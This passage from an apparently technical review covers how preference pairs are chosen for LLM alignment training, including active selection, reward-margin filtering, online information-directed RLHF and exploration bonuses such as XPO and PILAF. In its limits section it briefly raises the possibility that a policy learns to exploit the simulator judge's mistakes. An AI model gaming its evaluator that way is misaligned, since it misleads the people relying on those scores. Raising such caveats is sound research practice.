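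*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect on mathematics problems. Pairs from a 7-billion and a 3-billion-parameter model, with no check of the answers, improved an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model about as much as checked solutions from DeepSeek R1. But training on pairs in which the chosen solution was wrong and the rejected one right also raised accuracy slightly above the starting 71.1%, so some of the benefit on such tasks may come from something other than preferring the better solution. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports a case where the method failed. Training a stronger student to prefer the outputs of a 7-billion-parameter search model to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family lowered the student's score on a question-answering benchmark by 1.3 points.

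### ActiveUltraFeedback

Pairing two fixed models needs no labels, but it also gives no control over which pairs have a useful gap. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, look for wide pairs prompt by prompt. Their system handles 64 prompts at a time:

1. Thirty open models from 12 families, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each answer every prompt.
2. An epistemic neural network, made of 20 small heads on a frozen reward model, predicts each response's reward. The spread between the heads sets a lower and an upper bound.
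3. A selection rule picks two of the thirty responses.
4. A model judge, Qwen 3 235B, rates both from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. The response with the higher average becomes the chosen one.
5. The heads train on the labels collected so far, and the next batch begins.

Several of the rules they compare come from research on dueling bandits, and two are new:

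- **InfoMax** picks the pair whose preference probability has the widest confidence interval, however good or bad the responses are.
- **Double Thompson sampling** draws a random reward for each response from between its bounds and takes the highest. It then repeats the draw until a different response comes out on top.
- **Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS)**, which is new, takes the highest response from one draw and the lowest from another.
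- **DeltaUCB**, also new, picks the pair with the largest gap that the bounds allow, which is one response's upper bound minus the other's lower bound.

Suppose the bounds for the vaccine answers are 3.8 to 4.2 for A, 3.7 to 4.1 for B and 0.5 to 1.5 for C, and an erratic small model adds an answer D with bounds of 1 to 4. InfoMax picks C and D, because D is so uncertain. Double Thompson sampling almost always picks A and B. DRTS usually picks A and C, and DeltaUCB always does.

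Melikidze and colleagues used each rule to build a dataset from about 61,000 prompts. On each dataset they trained one policy with DPO and one reward model, both starting from the Tülu 3 model that Geng and colleagues used. The policy gain in the table is the average improvement on four benchmarks, from a starting score of 0.506. The reward model gain is the improvement on RewardBench 2, from a starting score of 0.290.

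| Rule | Judge's mean score, chosen / rejected | Policy gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 / 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 / 3.16 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 / 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS | 4.75 / 1.97 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 / 2.11 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Qwen 3 32B over 0.6B | 4.55 / 2.92 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Double Thompson sampling found slightly better chosen responses than DRTS, yet its policy gained less than a fifth as much. Good chosen responses are evidently not enough if the rejected ones are nearly as good. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, give a formula that explains this. If chosen responses follow a distribution $\pi_w$ and rejected ones independently follow $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

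$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

When the two distributions are the same, the ratio is 1 and the policy doesn't change. But Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen responses matters most, because changing the quality of the rejected ones had little effect in their experiments. Both results make sense if the gap has to reach a certain size but widening it further helps little. The table also fits this explanation, since the two fixed Qwen models have a gap of 1.6 points and the largest policy gain, ahead of DRTS with a gap of 2.8.

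The methods rank differently for reward models. The fixed Qwen pair was best for the policy but by far the worst for the reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to its lack of variety. A reward model trained on it could succeed just by recognising which of the two models wrote a response. InfoMax gave the smallest policy gain in the table but did at least as well as random selection for the reward model. The new rules' lead on reward models largely disappeared over five repeated runs, in which DRTS and DeltaUCB averaged gains of 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the single random run. Their policy gains held up better, at 0.114 and 0.101.

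AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a model judge compares chat answers, accounts for about half of the policy gain from DRTS. Without it, DRTS gained 0.083 on average and random selection 0.036, so pairs with a wide gap still do better, mostly because of TruthfulQA. Switching the training loss from DPO to SimPO, a variant that drops the reference policy and averages over response length, helped random pairs more than selecting pairs with DRTS helped under DPO. With SimPO, random pairs gained 0.166 and DRTS pairs 0.181.

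### What the wide pairs save

With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB produced better policies than 60,000 random ones. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match those trained on a full dataset collected without active selection.

The method needs fewer labels but more responses. A set of 10,000 selected pairs requires 300,000 responses, while 60,000 random pairs require 120,000. Melikidze and colleagues estimate 600 GPU hours for generating all thirty responses to every prompt and another 600 for judging them. At those rates, the extra responses take about 59 GPU hours, or about $240 at the $4 an hour assumed earlier. Human labels for the 50,000 additional random pairs would cost $65,000 at $1.30 each, so with human annotators the method would save a lot of money if the results carried over. With the paper's model judge, labelling those pairs takes about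 33 GPU hours, less than the extra generation.

A smaller pool takes less compute, but it has to include weak models. DRTS gained 0.090 with the five largest and five smallest models, compared with 0.112 for the full pool in the same test. With only the 15 largest models, it gained 0.017. Oh and colleagues may have found so little benefit from active selection partly because they drew all their candidates from a single policy, which probably left few pairs with a large quality gap.

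Developers who only want to train a policy with DPO can use the fixed Qwen pair, which needs only two responses per prompt and no labels. With SimPO and IPO, two alternatives to DPO, the fixed pair did worse than random pairs. It also requires a model family that is competent in the subject.

### Large or small margins

Other researchers disagree about whether to keep pairs with large or small reward margins (gaps) when selecting from datasets that already have labels.

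*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) favours pairs with a large quality gap. A small error in the annotator's scoring can reverse the label of a close pair, and noisy labels shrink the learned weights towards zero, where the model predicts that either response is equally likely to be preferred. The paper's method combines the margin from an explicit reward model with the implicit margin from a small DPO-trained model, and gives low priority to pairs for which either margin is small. Training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback gave win rates 3 to 8 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than training on all of it.

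In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit margin. Across four datasets, policies trained on these pairs had length-adjusted win rates 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than policies trained on a random 10%. Qi and colleagues and *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) both argue that DPO makes larger updates when the margin is near zero. But Qi and colleagues rank pairs by signed margin, so they first select pairs where the scoring model prefers the response labeled as worse. If the model disagrees with more than 10% of the labels, every selected pair has a negative margin, and their argument covers only positive margins.

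Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, discard the kind of pair that Qi and colleagues keep. They train models on half the data, compute the DPO loss on the other half, and treat pairs with a high loss as too difficult. The loss is $-\log\sigma(d)$, so it rises as the signed implicit margin $d$ falls. Dropping the hardest half of UltraFeedback improved win rates for four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On a smaller dataset, the best share of pairs to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model, which suggests that larger models can learn from harder pairs.

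Gao and colleagues doubt that mislabelling is the cause, because reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs did not help. That test would detect pairs with the wrong label but not near-ties, where the label is mostly noise whether or not it is reversed.

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for two quantities. An explicit margin estimates $\Delta$, how much better one response is. An implicit margin is $d$, how much of that difference the policy has already learned. The average push in DPO, $\sigma(\Delta)-\sigma(d)$, is largest when the first is large and the second small. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, build a similar idea into a score:

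$$M_{AP} = |m| - |d|$$

Here $m$ is the explicit margin, the reward model's estimate of $\Delta$. The absolute values protect against errors in the reward model. In one of their examples, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the policy favoured the correct one by 5.5. A plain difference would be 11.7, about seven times the dataset's average, and would rank the mislabelled pair near the top. With absolute values the score is 0.7, below the average of 1.3. When Huang and colleagues trained two models on the top 40% of pairs ranked by various measures, this score gave the best results.

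The distinction does not resolve the conflict between Gao and Qi, since both use implicit margins. But they compute these margins with different models and keep different shares of the data. Gao's scoring models were trained on the same dataset as the policy, while Qi's came from a separate training run. Qi and colleagues tested Gao's method but kept the easiest 10% of pairs instead of the easiest half, and on UltraFeedback it did worse than random selection. A policy probably learns the easiest 10% almost at once.

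Lee and colleagues found that training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps in judged quality worked about as well on reasoning tasks as training on all 16,500. They did not test a random 5,000, which might have done nearly as well. Widening the gap between the two models that generated the pairs helped little on mathematics, the subject of the training data, but steadily improved results on science and code.

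Most of these filters reduce training time but not the number of labels needed. Qi, Gao and Deng all start from labelled datasets, and computing a signed margin requires knowing which response was labelled as better. Huang and colleagues' score uses only absolute differences, so a developer with a reasonable reward model could apply it before buying any labels, as Melikidze and colleagues do with DRTS and DeltaUCB.

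## Online training that queries where the reward model is unsure

Melikidze and colleagues chose their pairs from the responses of thirty fixed models. An online system instead draws its candidates from the policy being trained, so each label can influence the policy's later responses. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, published in March 2026, Asghari and colleagues train online and request labels for the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their policy matched one trained offline on 200,000. They project that the saving would grow to a thousandfold at a million labels.

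### A forerunner with a fixed policy

An earlier Google DeepMind paper by Dwaracherla and colleagues, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, tested how to select pairs while keeping the policy, Gemini Nano, fixed. In each round, Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses to each of 32 prompts, a selection rule picked two per prompt, and a simulator built on the larger Gemini Pro labelled them. The labels trained only the reward model, which in most versions was an ensemble of ten small networks on top of Gemini Nano. For the final test, Gemini Nano again wrote 100 responses per prompt, and the system returned the one with the highest estimated reward.

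The simulator's labels were noisy. Two labels for the same pair agreed only about 62% of the time on average, as expected if each label favored the better response about three times in four.

Double Thompson sampling gave the highest win rates. It needed about a tenth of the labels to match the win rate that random pairs reached with 30,000. Infomax, which selects only the most uncertain pair, did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept requesting labels for responses that earlier labels had shown to be poor.

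All the win rates eventually levelled off. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's limited capacity, but the fixed policy is probably another cause. If a model writes a certain excellent answer once in 10,000 attempts, a set of 100 attempts will include it only 1% of the time. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* reports that a version of its system with a fixed policy stopped improving once the reward model had converged.

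The 2026 system also trains the policy, and it returns to infomax. Asghari and colleagues don't discuss the change. One plausible reason is that an improving policy stops producing poor responses, so infomax selects fewer of them for labelling. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* also found that maximising uncertainty trained a better policy than double Thompson sampling, which tends to pick two good responses with little difference between them. Using Thompson sampling to pick the first response, then picking the response whose comparison with it was most uncertain, did better than either method alone.

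### One batch, step by step

The policy is a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, fine-tuned on example answers but not yet on preferences. The 200,000 training prompts come from an internal Google collection that covers writing, coding, mathematics and other common uses. Each batch then runs as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts. It samples every token from the five most probable ones, which makes the responses varied.
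2. Sixteen responses form 120 pairs. Each of the 100 ensemble members predicts the probability that the annotator will prefer the first response of a pair, and the system selects the pair for which these predictions have the highest variance.
3. The simulator labels the 64 selected pairs.
4. The labels update the main reward model, including its transformer. The ensemble's trained heads then learn from the same labels, and only in this second step does the transformer stay frozen.
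5. The policy receives an update based on two pairs per prompt, each used in both orders. One is the labelled pair, and the other consists of the responses with the highest and lowest estimated rewards.
6. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 further prompts, which get no labels. It receives a second update from pairs that the reward model selects.

One example prompt asked for the main reason, according to an article, for a 1933 order on gold. The response pair with the lowest variance was two nearly identical sentences. In the pair with the highest variance, both responses reached the same conclusion but supported it differently, one with a list of background facts and the other with a quotation from the article. Labeling the second pair can teach the reward model which kind of support annotators prefer.

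The label affects the policy only through the reward model. If an annotator picks the worse response by mistake, a reward model trained on enough similar pairs may still give the better one a 70% chance of being preferred. The policy then moves towards the better response, whereas DPO would move it towards the worse one. Asghari and colleagues also tried online methods without a reward model. The best of these did somewhat better than offline training but fell well short of their online method with a reward model.

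### The policy update

For a prompt $X$, a response $Y$ and the response $Y'$ it is paired with, the update to the policy's weights is

$$\Delta\theta = \Big(p_\phi(Y \succ Y' \mid X) - \tfrac12 + \epsilon\Big)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(Y \mid X) \;-\; \beta \sum_{\ell} \pi_{\bar\theta}(Y_\ell \mid X, Y_{<\ell})\,\nabla_\theta \log \frac{\pi_{\bar\theta}(Y_\ell \mid X, Y_{<\ell})}{\pi_\theta(Y_\ell \mid X, Y_{<\ell})}$$

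Here $p_\phi$ is the reward model's predicted preference probability, $Y_\ell$ is the response's token at position $\ell$, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant. The first term raises or lowers the probability of the whole response. If the reward model gives $Y$ an 80% chance of being preferred to $Y'$, the signal without $\epsilon$ is +0.3 for $Y$ and −0.3 for $Y'$. The magnitude of this signal is at most 0.5, so a response with an extreme estimated reward cannot dominate the batch.

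The second term keeps the policy close to an anchor, whose weights are a moving average of the policy's own:

$$\bar\theta_{t+1} = \eta\,\bar\theta_t + (1-\eta)\,\theta_{t+1}$$

With $\eta = 0.99$, for example, the anchor would mostly reflect the last few hundred updates. The standard KL penalty limits how far the policy can move in total because its reference policy is fixed, whereas a moving anchor limits only how fast the policy moves. The formula for the best policy under a fixed reference therefore doesn't apply, and the update doesn't stop the policy from eventually moving far from its starting point.

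### Why a small constant prevents collapse

With earlier online methods, the win rate drops after some number of batches, which Asghari and colleagues call "tanking". Developers can return to a checkpoint from before the drop or lower the learning rate to delay it, but both remedies led to worse policies in their experiments. Adding $\epsilon$ to every signal, which they call an "affirmative nudge", prevented the drop without a lower learning rate. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the signals in the example would become +0.35 and −0.25.

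Asghari and colleagues do not explain why this works. If the responses were a fair sample from the current policy, the constant would have no effect on average, because probabilities always sum to one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\epsilon\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = \epsilon\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = 0$$

If the responses come from some other distribution $\mu$, the same average equals $-\epsilon\,\nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which pulls the policy towards $\mu$. The responses in this system don't follow the policy's distribution, because the system draws every token from the five most probable and picks many of the responses for having the highest or lowest estimated reward. The constant therefore probably shifts probability towards tokens that are already likely under the policy, and away from the thousands of others.

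This would counteract a weakness of negative signals. Lowering the probability of a bad response does not determine which responses become more likely instead, and some of these may be nonsense. The update is a variant of the method that Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024) developed in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*. They found that a policy can learn from good examples alone without a KL term, but needs one to learn from bad examples.

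The closest experimental evidence comes from Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The model that wrote the responses was refreshed only once every 250 updates. The training signal for each response was its reward minus a baseline. When the baseline equalled the average reward for the prompt, all seven runs collapsed. Lowering the baseline by 0.1, which adds 0.1 to every signal, kept training stable.

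For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, Arnal and colleagues prove that this threshold is sharp. With a baseline below the average reward, repeated updates on responses from the same source lead to a policy at least as good as that source. When the baseline reaches the average, the policy suddenly narrows, usually to a single response. Performance tended to be best just below the threshold, which is a reason to keep the constant small.

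Without $\epsilon$, the update of Asghari and colleagues is exactly at this threshold, because they use each pair in both orders and the two signals, $p - \tfrac12$ and $(1-p) - \tfrac12$, always sum to zero. Their responses are much fresher than those of Arnal and colleagues, so the match is imperfect, but it helps explain why a small constant is beneficial.

### Four algorithms and two gains

| Algorithm | Source of the labelled responses | Pair that gets the label | Training |
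|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | Two random responses | Reward model first, then the policy |
| Periodic | Policy from the previous round | Two random responses | Both start afresh every 25,600 labels |
| Online | Current policy | Two random responses out of 16 | Both learn after every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | Current policy | The pair with the highest variance out of 16 | As online, plus the ensemble |

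Only the labels are offline in this baseline. The policy still generates new responses while it trains against the finished reward model, so the baseline is stronger than a method that never samples again. Asghari and colleagues also saved the policy every 160 updates and kept the version with the highest win rate on 1,000 separate prompts.

The final comparison measured win rates against the starting policy on another 1,000 prompts. All three alternatives did much better than offline training, and the information-directed algorithm did best. Offline training needed more than 200,000 labels to match the win rate that this algorithm reached with 20,000 labels.

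That tenfold saving includes the effect of every difference between the first and last rows of the table. Besides using newer responses, the step from offline to online training adds the constant $\epsilon$, trains the policy on the best and worst of sixteen responses, and includes the extra update on unlabelled prompts. The step from online to information-directed training is a cleaner test of choosing pairs, because the only other change is a small network in place of the reward model's linear output layer, and that network did not improve the other algorithms.

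Asghari and colleagues describe both gains as enormous, but they only plot the win rates and do not state how many labels each step saves. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* used smaller models and a narrower task, and its active method needed two to five times fewer labels than online training on random pairs. If choosing pairs saved roughly as much for Asghari and colleagues, their other changes would account for the remaining factor of two to five. Oh and colleagues' negative result does not rule out such a gain, because they did not test selection by an ensemble of reward models.

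At $1.30 per label, collecting 180,000 fewer labels saves $234,000. The information-directed algorithm also generates fewer responses than the offline run. At 32 responses per label, it generates 640,000 in total. The offline run generates 800,000, with 400,000 for labelling and, at one policy update per batch, another 400,000 while training the policy.

Waiting for annotators is a more serious obstacle. The 20,000 labels arrive in about 313 batches, and each batch must be finished before the next begins. If 64 annotators work in parallel and each batch takes five minutes, the total wait is 26 hours. At the pace of Skywork's annotators, 20,000 labels would take seven to ten weeks, and 200,000 would take well over a year. Refreshing the policy less often would reduce the number of interruptions.

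### The projected thousandfold gain

To project the saving for larger budgets, Asghari and colleagues fit a curve to the win rates of the offline and information-directed algorithms:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here $n$ is the number of labels, $a$ is the number at which the policy matches its starting point, and $b$ sets how fast it improves after that. The share of comparisons the policy loses, $1 - w$, falls by the same proportion every time $n$ doubles. Ten times as many labels would remove 21% of these losses if $b = 0.1$ and 40% if $b = 0.22$.

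Let $a_0$ and $b_0$ describe the offline curve, and $a_1$ and $b_1$ the information-directed one. Offline training matches $n$ information-directed labels with $N$ labels of its own when $(N/a_0)^{-b_0} = (n/a_1)^{-b_1}$. Solving for $N$ and dividing by $n$ gives the gain:

$$G(n) = \frac{N}{n} = \frac{a_0}{a_1^{\,b_1/b_0}}\; n^{\,b_1/b_0 - 1}$$

The gain is therefore a power of $n$ and grows without limit whenever $b_1$ is larger than $b_0$. A gain that rises from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million grows a hundredfold while the number of labels grows fiftyfold. The exponent $b_1/b_0 - 1$ must then be $\log 100 / \log 50$, or about 1.18, so $b_1$ is about 2.2 times $b_0$. The same formula gives a gain of about 150 at 200,000 labels.

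A gain of 1,000 at a million labels means that offline training would need a billion labels to do as well. That is 5,000 times the largest budget in the experiment, so the projection depends mostly on how the offline curve continues. The text gives no error range, although small errors in the curve's slope would change the projection a lot. If both curves still pass through the point where the gain is 10, a true $b_0$ 20% higher would reduce the projected gain from 1,000 to about 240, and one 20% lower would raise it to about 8,400.

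The formula also assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100%. Because the evaluation averages the simulator's preference probabilities, this requires the reward difference between the trained policy and its starting point to keep growing. If the best answers a 9-billion-parameter model can write are on average only about 3 points better, the win rate will level off at around 95%. Win rates did level off in the 2024 experiments. If the offline curve levels off below the other algorithm's win rate, no number of offline labels will close the gap, and the gain will be infinite even if the policies differ only slightly.

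For this reason, a large gain in label efficiency can correspond to a moderate difference in quality. If $b_0$ were 0.1, a thousandfold gain would mean that, with a million labels each, the information-directed policy loses half as often as the offline one. That would be a valuable improvement, but smaller than a reader might expect from "1,000x". The tenfold gain was measured, while the thousandfold gain is better read as a hypothesis about how the two curves will diverge.

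### Limits of the evidence

The same Gemini-based simulator supplies the labels and judges the results. A policy that learns to exploit the simulator's mistakes therefore scores higher, and the algorithm that learns the simulator's preferences fastest may benefit most. The paper reports no results from a second judge or from standard benchmarks. It compares answers directly on only one problem, a multiple-choice question about walking speed. The offline policy made an algebra mistake and concluded that none of the options was correct, while the information-directed policy found the right one.

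Asghari and colleagues also developed all four algorithms themselves, including the offline baseline, by trial and error, and did not run other teams' published systems in the same setting. They may have tuned the offline version as carefully as the others, but a better offline baseline would reduce both the tenfold figure and the projection.

Other teams cannot easily check this, because the paper is explicitly not meant to give enough detail to reproduce the results. The prompts are internal, and it does not give the values of $\epsilon$, $\beta$ or $\eta$. Anyone rebuilding the system would also have to guess what the update formula means. The KL divergence between two policies at a given position sums over every possible token, but the printed penalty includes only the token in the response. Taken literally, this penalty would raise the probability of every sampled token, much as $\epsilon$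 does. The formula is probably shorthand for the full sum.

### Later work

No independent replication appears to have been published by early December 2026. The nearest follow-up, *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026), cites the DeepMind paper but builds on the open-source system from *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*. It addresses how to choose the prompts as well as the responses, a question Asghari and colleagues left for future work.

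In AERO, the policy generates 20 responses to each prompt, and every member of a reward ensemble votes for the best one. If the votes are widely split, the prompt goes to the annotator. Otherwise, the ensemble labels a pair itself. The policy trains on both kinds of label, but the reward models train only on the annotator's, so that they do not reinforce their own mistakes.

The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The judge did not supply the training labels, and each row comes from a single run.

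| Method | Labels | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 29.7% |
| Online DPO, random pairs | 38,400 | 40.5% |
| *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* | 27,300 | 44.4% |
| AERO, first checkpoint | 6,600 | 40.6% |
| AERO, final checkpoint | 18,300 | 44.4% |

AERO matched online DPO with about a sixth of the labels, and the earlier active method with about a third fewer labels. The first saving is substantial, particularly since the baseline is already online, but it comes from the extra training on the ensemble's own labels as well as the choice of prompts and pairs.

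In a separate test on a 1-billion-parameter model, Singhal and colleagues isolated the effect of prompt choice by sending the same share of prompts to the annotator at random and leaving the rest of the method unchanged. Over three runs, choosing prompts by disagreement gave a higher average win rate at every label budget they compared. This supports the idea that disagreement between reward models identifies useful labels, although the annotator was again a reward model, and one that always picks the response it scores higher.

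## Whether exploration must be deliberate

Asghari and colleagues choose each pair to label from sixteen responses that the policy has just generated. If the policy generates a much better answer only once in a million attempts, no rule for choosing among sixteen responses is likely to find it. Theorists call this approach passive exploration because it relies on the policy's randomness to produce new responses. Deliberate exploration changes the training or the sampling so that the policy generates responses it would otherwise rarely produce.

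Whether deliberate exploration is necessary depends heavily on the strength of the KL penalty and the range of the rewards. For this reason, the papers that prove it is necessary and those that prove it is not conflict less than they seem to.

### Regret and coverage

Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's average reward minus its KL penalty. Regret adds up how far the learner's policies fall short of the best one over $T$ rounds, each usually one comparison:

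$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)\big]$$

For a policy that never improves, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds $T$. Ignoring constants, the average regret per round after 10,000 rounds is about 0.01 if total regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, and about 0.0009 if it grows like $\log T$.

Coverage describes how often the reference policy produces the responses that matter. A common measure is the largest ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over all responses and candidate policies. When coverage is poor, some candidate policy often produces a response that the reference policy hardly ever produces.

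Suppose one answer has a reward of 1, all others have a reward of 0, and the reference policy produces the good answer once in a million attempts. At $\beta = 0.05$, the best policy multiplies the odds of that answer by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, and produces it 99.8% of the time. A learner that has never sampled the answer has no evidence that favors leaving the reference policy, so it loses 0.31 points every round. It would need a million samples, on average, to get the answer once.

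Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that online DPO can get stuck in this way. For a problem with two responses and $\beta$ below about 0.087, they construct a reference policy with which online DPO may stay at least 1/8 short of the optimum for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. That is only six rounds at $\beta = 0.05$, but 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$. The bound is loose, as the example above shows, but the number of rounds does grow exponentially in $1/\beta$. Drawing fresh responses doesn't help if they come from a policy that almost never produces the right one.

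### Optimism as a bonus

The classic remedy in reinforcement learning is optimism, which means acting on the most favourable estimate that is still consistent with the data. The learner earns a high reward if the estimate is right, and otherwise collects data that correct it.

Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO) adds optimism to DPO with one extra term. In each round, the annotator compares a response from the current policy with a response $\tilde y$ from the reference policy. The next policy then minimises

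$$\alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i) + \sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x_i, y_{w,i}, y_{l,i})$$

The first sum lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy has written, which leaves more probability for responses it has not written. Suppose the labels so far compare only answers A and B. The DPO loss then fixes the ratio between their probabilities but does not constrain the probability of an unseen answer C. The bonus shifts probability from A and B to C, so the policy soon writes C and the annotator can judge it. If C is bad, the DPO loss reduces its probability again.

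The formula behind DPO connects the bonus to optimism. In that formula, the highest value of the objective that any policy can reach, $\beta \log Z(x)$, equals $r(x,y) - \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. For a given reward, a lower $\pi(\tilde y \mid x)$ implies a higher value, so the bonus favours policies that would be optimal if much better answers existed.

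XPO's guarantee replaces coverage by the reference policy with coverability, which measures how well the best possible sampling distribution would cover all the candidate policies. In the one-in-a-million problem, if there are only two answers, the reference policy's coverage ratio is a million, whereas an even mixture of the two answers gives a ratio of at most 2. Up to logarithms, XPO's shortfall after $T$ rounds is at most about

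$$(V + R)\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C \log |\Pi|}{T}}$$

where $C$ is the coverability, $R$ the range of the rewards, $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies, and $V/\beta$ a limit on how far their log-probabilities may differ from the reference policy's. The factor $e^{1/\beta}$ has gone, but $e^{2R}$ remains. Since the shortfall falls only with the square root of $T$, the number of labels grows with $e^{4R}$, which is 55 if rewards range over 1 point and 163,000 if they range over 3.

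The proof also assumes that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the policy class contains the optimal policy, and that each round minimises the loss exactly. The last assumption is doubtful for a neural network, and Xie and colleagues expect the minimisation to become harder as $\beta$ shrinks, which is when exploration is most useful. The bonus also does not determine which unseen responses should gain probability. Nearly all of them are gibberish, so the method depends on the network generalising sensibly.

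### Comparing with the right response

An optimistic learner can still select the wrong comparisons, as Li and Yan (2025) show in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* with examples of three responses each.

In their example for Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization (VPO), a method closely related to XPO, response A has reward 1, and responses B and C have reward 0. The reference policy writes all three equally often. VPO draws both responses from the current policy, and its bonus measures improvement over a fixed comparison policy, which in this example mostly writes A. If A does not appear in the first pair, the bonus leads the learner to assume that B or C might be much better than A. The learner then keeps comparing B with C, which gives it no information about A. With at least 16% probability, the policy stays half a point short of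 optimal for up to $\tfrac12 e^{R/\beta}$ rounds, or about 11,000 if $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Without the bonus, the learner would probably have sampled A within a few rounds, since the reference policy writes it a third of the time.

XPO avoids this by comparing new responses with the reference policy's, but that fails when the reference policy is bad. Suppose it nearly always writes an answer with reward 0, while two rare answers have rewards of 10 and 8. Both beat the usual answer almost every time, so the labels don't show which of the two is better. At $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that treats them as equal loses about 0.93 points. Li and Yan prove that this failure can last for a number of rounds exponential in the reward range, although their bound guarantees only a 1 in 64 chance of it.

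Their own method compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy and measures the bonus against the current policy. As training improves both policies, the comparisons stay close enough to be informative. Regret grows no faster than order $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, which is $T^{0.52}$ at $\beta = 0.1$, with no exponential dependence on the reward range or $1/\beta$.

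This removes the $e^{2R}$ that Xie and colleagues considered intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model, but only in a setting with no prompts and a short list of unrelated responses. The bound grows at least with the square of the number of responses. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write $10^{500}$ different 100-token answers, so the bound is too large to be directly useful for language models. Li and Yan did not test the method on a language model.

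### PILAF

*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) also changes where responses come from, but for a different reason. DPO's average push on a pair is $\sigma(\Delta) - \sigma(d)$, where $\Delta$ is the true quality gap and $d$ is the difference in implicit reward. To raise the objective $J$ as fast as possible, the push should be proportional to $\Delta - d$. If $\Delta = 1$ and $d = 0$, DPO's push is 0.23. If $\Delta = 4$ and $d = 3$, the implicit reward is wrong by the same amount, but the push is only 0.03.

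PILAF compensates by sampling pairs with a large $d$ more often. It uses two altered versions of the policy:

$$\pi^+ \propto \pi_\theta\, e^{\hat r_\theta}, \qquad \pi^- \propto \pi_\theta\, e^{-\hat r_\theta}$$

About half the time, both responses come from the current policy. Otherwise, one comes from $\pi^+$ and the other from $\pi^-$. The exact mixing proportions multiply a pair's frequency by a factor proportional to $e^{d} + 2 + e^{-d}$, the reciprocal of the sigmoid's slope $\sigma'(d)$. Relative to pairs with $d = 0$, pairs with $d = 3$ are therefore 5.5 times as common as they would be under plain sampling. For small errors, this reweighting cancels the flattening of the sigmoid.

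In practice, Feng and colleagues adjust the scores (logits) from which the model computes each token's probability. If $h_\theta$ and $h_{\text{ref}}$ are the scores of the policy and the reference policy, $\pi^+$ uses $(1+\beta)h_\theta - \beta h_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi^-$ uses $(1-\beta)h_\theta + \beta h_{\text{ref}}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, $\pi^+$ increases the effect of training so far by 10% and $\pi^-$ reduces it by 10%. Each altered response requires running both models, so generating a pair takes 1.5 times as much computation on average.

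The PILAF experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. The Skywork reward model both labelled the pairs and graded the results. The objective was the reward minus 0.1 times the KL divergence.

| Sampling | Iterative: reward | Iterative: objective | Online: reward | Online: objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two responses from the policy | −10.16 | −13.68 | −4.96 | −7.11 |
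| Best and worst of eight by implicit reward | −10.13 | −13.37 | −5.54 | −6.77 |
| Policy and reference policy, with XPO's loss | −10.51 | −12.80 | −6.42 | −8.07 |
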